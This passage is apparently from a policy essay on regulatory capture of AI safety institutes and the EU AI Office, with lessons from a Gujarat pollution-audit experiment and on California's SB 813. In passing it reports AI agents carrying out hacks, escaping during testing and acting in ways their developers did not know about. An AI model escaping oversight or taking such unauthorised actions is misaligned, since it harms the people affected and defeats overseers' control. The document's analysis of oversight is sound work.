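Until August 2026 the AI Office's supervision was "very cooperative", according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents developers, so he saw it from their side. The office sent its first formal requests for information late that month. (Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.)

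In some requests, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks on compliance. A company that had published nothing but had joined the talks was apparently left out of this second group. The office may have wanted to focus on companies it knew least about, as Carpenter's neutral regulator would, but the choice also rewards firms for being pleasant to deal with.

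OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In early November it sent them further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe.

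Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that developers must report serious incidents and had done so, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. In those cases, a legal duty to report cannot give the Commission the missing information.

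The AI Act may also not cover models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question, and lawyers disagree about the answer, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act mainly governs models that companies put on the EU market, and a company may not yet have released the model it is testing.

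By 24 November the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged it to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission is building its own test environments to check such claims, in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so even a regulator with legal powers may need developers' help to design its tests.

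Four months is too short a time to call this leniency. Regulators normally ask questions before they punish anyone, and a court might overturn a fine based on an incomplete file. If the office has serious evidence of a breach in 2027 and still only sends letters, the suspicion of leniency will be more reasonable.

### The three bodies side by side

| | US institute | British institute | EU AI Office |
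|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
| Source of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, which American officials may be able to interrupt | Law, along with voluntary briefings |
| Funding | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in 2026. Developers help to fund research grants | The Commission's public funds |
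| Publication | No assessments of American models since June 2026 | Publishes test results and names some developers | Announces requests and has named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, but has not published the answers |
| Staff ties | Head of safety came from OpenAI. White House removed a director from Anthropic | Several leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Campaigners alleged conflicts at consultancies hired for the Code |

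Money probably explains some of the difference between the British and US institutes. Neither has legal power over developers, and the British one, which is richer, has more staff and gets more credit for finding flaws. But the US institute didn't stop publishing assessments for lack of money. It published them on the same $10 million a year until White House officials stopped it. The British institute's freedom to publish may depend more on ministers, who have chosen not to interfere but could change their minds.

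A statute seems to help in getting answers that a developer would prefer not to give. The British institute can ask how many times a company's agents have escaped, but only the AI Office can fine the company for a misleading reply. But legal power has not made the office more open. The British institute told the public about its July incident within a week, while the Commission has not named all the companies it questioned in August.

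Mythos 5.1 is a useful case because a large budget and a strict law may both have failed to secure access to it. The British institute's director said that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. If that is right, the AI Office did not have it either, although its new powers were already in force. Those powers may not have applied, since a developer can keep a model off the European market. Either way, access depended on decisions in Washington and San Francisco that European funding and law could not control.

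Three cases are too few to show which cause matters most, because the bodies differ in too many ways at once. For example, none of them has both a small budget and strong legal powers, so there is no way to tell whether a statute would have made up for the US institute's lack of money. The bodies also do different jobs. The AI Office enforces a law, so its caution about naming companies may be proper, though the same caution would be odd in a research institute.

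The cases aren't independent either. All three institutes deal with many of the same developers, and a White House decision can silence one and cut off another in the same year. The comparison also can't show the effect of anything all three share. Each belongs to a larger body that also promotes AI, and this conflict of interest could be weakening all three without producing any difference between them.

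Researchers may learn more by studying changes within one body over time. If the British institute receives its £120 million while its legal position and access stay the same, they can check whether it publishes more critical findings or only more reports. Better models would complicate the comparison, since they give evaluators more to criticise. In the EU, by contrast, the change was in legal powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Researchers could compare how fully the same developers answered the EU's questions before and after that date, if the Commission let them see the replies.

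## Which safeguards reduce capture, and what do they cost?

Auditors can become much more honest when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board, the plants and the auditors all thought the reports were unreliable, even though the board could strike off an auditor for false reports and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Some auditors were probably inventing their measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit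 of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

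Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

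Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them by lottery than at their other plants. The false reports under the old system therefore did not come only from a few dishonest firms that the lottery excluded.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut back. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

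Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure what each part achieved. Auditors reported more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once. The parts may depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned by the lottery. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges that did the checks might eventually have started colluding with auditors. By a very tentative estimate, the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

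In 2015 the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditors, so officials cannot steer a lenient one to a favoured plant. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the board had still not introduced the repeat measurements, and suggested that it might lack staff or money, or that existing auditors might have used their influence. Two other Indian states considered the scheme but changed nothing. The reform worked in the experiment, but that version was stronger than the one Gujarat adopted, so the experiment does not show that the adopted version works.

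### What carries over to AI testing?

AI safety institutes already avoid the worst feature of the old system, because developers do not pay them for tests. But the institutes depend on developers for access. The Gujarat experiment did not have to solve that problem, because a plant that refused an audit risked closure (though roughly three in ten still submitted nothing each year). A developer can lawfully refuse to be tested, so it could do so if a lottery assigned it a strict tester.

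Repeat testing is the easiest part to copy, because an institute can do it without anyone's permission once it has the model. A second team could redo one evaluation in five without the first team knowing which. In the earlier example based on Laffont and Tirole's model, an evaluator tempted to hide a flaw would report it if her chance of exposure was at least 15%. Repeating one evaluation in five would be enough if the second team always found the flaw, since her chance of exposure would be 20%, but not if it missed the flaw half the time, which would lower her chance to 10%.

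A repeat test is harder to interpret for an AI model than for a factory chimney. Engineers can measure the same smoke with the same instruments, but two evaluators may disagree in good faith about how many tokens to allow or how hard to push a model. For their results to be comparable, they would need to test the same version of the model and follow a plan written before the first test. Honest findings may also lead to less change in AI than in pollution control. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the board could close them, but the US and British institutes cannot punish anyone.

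### A public-interest group with the regulator's powers

The conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate, such as trust and repeated dealings, also help them collude. In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite note that common remedies for capture, such as moving officials between posts and limiting their discretion, make cooperation harder too. They instead propose adding a public-interest group that would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company and have the same right to take the company to court.

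Collusion becomes more expensive when a consumer group has the same evidence as the responsible official and can go to court. Suppose a developer would gain $1 million from a softened finding and could win over the official with $600,000 in favours. If it also had to spend $600,000 to win over the group, the total would exceed the gain, and the developer would do better to accept the finding.

But a small charity may be much cheaper to influence than an official. If a $300,000 donation were enough to keep the group quiet, the total would be $900,000 and collusion would be profitable again. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the role, so that a rival could expose and replace a group that had been captured. A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they still underestimate how subtly interest groups can exert influence. A group might also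 have aims that the public does not share. For example, one that wanted to stop all AI development might try to suppress a reassuring result.

The proposal would be difficult to apply to the US or British institute. A right to sue would achieve little where developers have no legal duty to pass a test, and a developer that tests voluntarily might stop if a campaign group joined the meetings. The group would also learn how to attack models that millions of people use, so its staff would need security checks, and the government could exclude critics by denying them clearance. The EU is a better place to try the proposal because developers there have legal duties that a group could ask a court to enforce.

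Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. The legal scholar Dorit Reiss (2012) also argues that companies can help regulators avoid harmful side effects, so researchers should study when a close relationship serves the public rather than assume it never does. For example, an engineer at an AI developer may know that a test will give a false alarm. A safeguard that stopped her from telling the institute would make the institute more independent but its findings less accurate.

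### Guaranteed access

A law that entitled an institute to test every powerful model before release would reduce capture through control of access, because a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. The law would need to specify how much time testers get and whether they can switch off the model's safeguards. Otherwise a developer could comply by offering two days with a heavily restricted version.

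Compulsory access could make developers less helpful. A company that volunteers for a test may lend the institute engineers to explain strange results, while one that objects to the test may provide only what its lawyers say it must. The institute could test more models but understand each less well. The law would also do little about a model that a developer kept in another country, as Europe found with Mythos 5.1. Developers would also have a strong reason to lobby over the law's wording, so they could capture the legislature instead of the institute.

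Governments could get part of the benefit by buying only from developers that accept testing. A company could still refuse, but it would lose government customers. A law would not have to cover companies that never sell to the state.

### A duty to publish

Publishing evaluations makes it riskier for evaluators to hide a finding and lets good evaluators build a reputation outside the company they tested. It also gives journalists, rival developers and campaign groups grounds to complain. It probably counters more forms of capture than any other protection for a public institute. These include a shared outlook with developers, since outsiders who don't hold that outlook can question the institute's reasoning.

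A published report may teach attackers how to exploit a flaw, though delaying publication can reduce this danger. An institute could tell the developer immediately, publish the flaw's severity after 60 days and keep the method of exploiting it secret until the developer had fixed the flaw. Where testing is voluntary, developers may still refuse to take part if they expect embarrassing headlines.

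A duty to publish finished reports would give a developer a reason to intervene before a report is finished. A director friendly to the developer could, for example, leave tests with damaging results incomplete. The duty should therefore begin before the test, with a public entry that records the model, the kind of risk and the planned date, so that outsiders can see when results are missing without explanation. The duty should also bind the politicians above the institute, because White House officials, not evaluators, reportedly stopped the US institute's publications.

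### Independent money

An institute with several years of secure funding has less need to show politicians a record of friendly cooperation. This reduces the risk of capture through the budget, but it also makes a bad institute harder to correct. If evaluators spent three years on fashionable research and neglected dangerous models, the legislature could do little about it because it had given up control of the budget.

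A levy on developers could raise the money without an annual fight in Congress. A 0.1% levy on a company with $50 billion in revenue would bring in $50 million a year, five times the US institute's appropriation. It would carry the risk Carpenter saw at the FDA, where dependence on company fees let the industry shape the debate about drug reviews. The Gujarat experiment suggests that setting the rate in advance and paying testers from a common pool could limit this risk, because a company could not reduce its bill by complaining about the testers. The pool would still shrink if the biggest contributor moved abroad.

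Neither method protects an institute from a legislature determined to close it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had its own source of funding, but Congress cut that funding.

### Limits on moving to industry

A cooling-off period bars officials from joining a company they oversaw for some time after they leave government. This reduces the influence of future job prospects on their oversight, but a short ban may hurt honest officials far more than dishonest ones.

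In the earlier example of an evaluator hoping for a better-paid job at a developer, hiding a flaw was worth an expected $50,000 to her. A one-year ban on taking such a job reduces this to $40,000, because she could earn the extra $200,000 a year for only four years instead of five. But if she had a 50% chance of getting the job without hiding anything, the ban also costs her an expected $100,000. The institute would have to pay her more or risk her joining a developer instead.

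The ban may also remove a good incentive. The SEC lawyers whom deHaan and colleagues studied seem to have been tougher when they hoped to join specialist law firms, because toughness demonstrated their skill to those firms. A long ban would make that demonstration less valuable.

A narrower rule would keep evaluators from testing the models of companies they have ties to. An evaluator who was applying to OpenAI could test Anthropic's models, and a recruit from Google DeepMind could sell her shares and spend two years testing other developers' models. This would let an institute hire people who know how the models work. A general ban on recruits from industry would have excluded several of the British institute's leaders. But the patent study found that examiners also favoured nearby firms that never hired them, so a rule that covers only current job applications would miss some of the problem.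 Assigning evaluators at random would help, because a developer could not arrange to get the one who most wanted to work there.

### Would private auditors be harder to capture?

Some supporters of private regulation want a "regulatory market", in which governments would license competing auditors and require each developer to hire one. The government would set the goals, such as preventing a model from helping with a biological attack, and the auditors would decide how to check that developers meet them.

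The case for licensed private auditors is that a developer could not capture the whole system by winning over one small office. Private auditors could pay salaries close to the industry's, so their staff would have less reason to want a developer's job. An auditor with many clients could stay in business after losing one, and would risk its licence and all its other business if it covered up a flaw.

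The opposing argument is that developers would shop for leniency, as the plants in Gujarat did. Competition there rewarded cheap, agreeable auditors. Credit ratings give further evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake.

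Which case is stronger depends on how many clients an auditor has and how well the government watches it. Suppose an auditor has seven clients that each pay it $10 million a year, and one threatens to leave unless its audit is lenient. If the auditor refuses, it keeps $60 million. If it agrees, it keeps $70 million unless the government finds out and takes away its licence, so agreeing earns it more on average if the chance of discovery is below about 14%. For an auditor with only two such clients, that threshold rises to 50%. Because there are few leading AI developers, many auditors could have only two clients.

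Reputation might give private auditors a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat, and they think reputation works better in markets with only a few auditors. But they say American experience shows that reputation is not enough without government oversight. Someone in government would therefore still have to repeat a sample of the private tests, which takes the same expertise that an AI safety institute needs. Private auditors could greatly increase the number of tests, but there would still need to be a public tester that developers cannot influence.

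### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor?

In September 2026, California and the White House endorsed outside audits of AI developers, but neither adopted the main lesson of the Gujarat experiment, that someone other than the audited company should choose the auditor.

| Scheme | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant could hire someone else, and the board could strike an auditor off |
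| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central pool | The board, but not the plant |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay, but the fee cannot depend on the result | The state can end an auditor's official status, and the law does not stop a developer from switching |
| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified |

SB 813 tells a state agency to designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. An auditor must be free of the developer's control, and the agency must have a procedure for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest. No developer has to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

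The ban on fees that depend on results removes the most obvious way to buy a lenient audit, but a developer can still pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The state's power to suspend auditors is useful, but Gujarat's board had a similar power, and auditors lied anyway because nobody checked their readings. SB 813 requires auditors to report each year on their methods, their funding and other changes, but it doesn't require repeat tests or publication of each audit's findings. The agency could fix part of this in its criteria, for example by requiring contracts that prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor without giving the state a reason.

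A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier, more ambitious version in which a new state commission would have set both minimum and advanced safety standards. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version might also have protected developers of certified models from liability. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. This gives developers less reason to shop around for a lenient audit, but also less reason to buy any audit.

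The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, which gives industry a legitimate way to take part. They must also include AI safety experts, so outsiders can participate too, but without the regulator's information or right to sue. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source, or sponsor, as Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit rather than a developer.

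Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry helps a hospital or a court identify a disreputable auditor, but it does not by itself change who hires the auditor. In this and other state audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, the clauses on how auditors are selected, paid and dismissed matter more than a general promise of independence.

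The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still because it is not law. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports.

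Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. An auditor who finds a serious flaw reports it to the client's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to tell the public. An independent committee could still help if managers were hiding problems from the directors, but it would help much less if the directors also wanted a quick release.

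The Accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A law that copied the Accord word for word would make audits compulsory but still let each company pick its auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

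Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to do so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and ask engineers about problems that an outsider would not hear about, which would reduce the developer's information advantage.

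Evaluators who work inside an AI company for years, eating lunch with its engineers every day, could come to identify with the company. In Kwak's account, an official at a bank regulator told an executive, "I'm one of you." Moving evaluators to a different developer every year would limit this, but they would have to learn a new company's systems just as they had begun to understand the last one's. The company could also ask them to leave, unless the contract says otherwise. A company's pledge to host evaluators would be stronger if it let an outside body choose and pay them, and allowed them to tell the public if the company sent them away.
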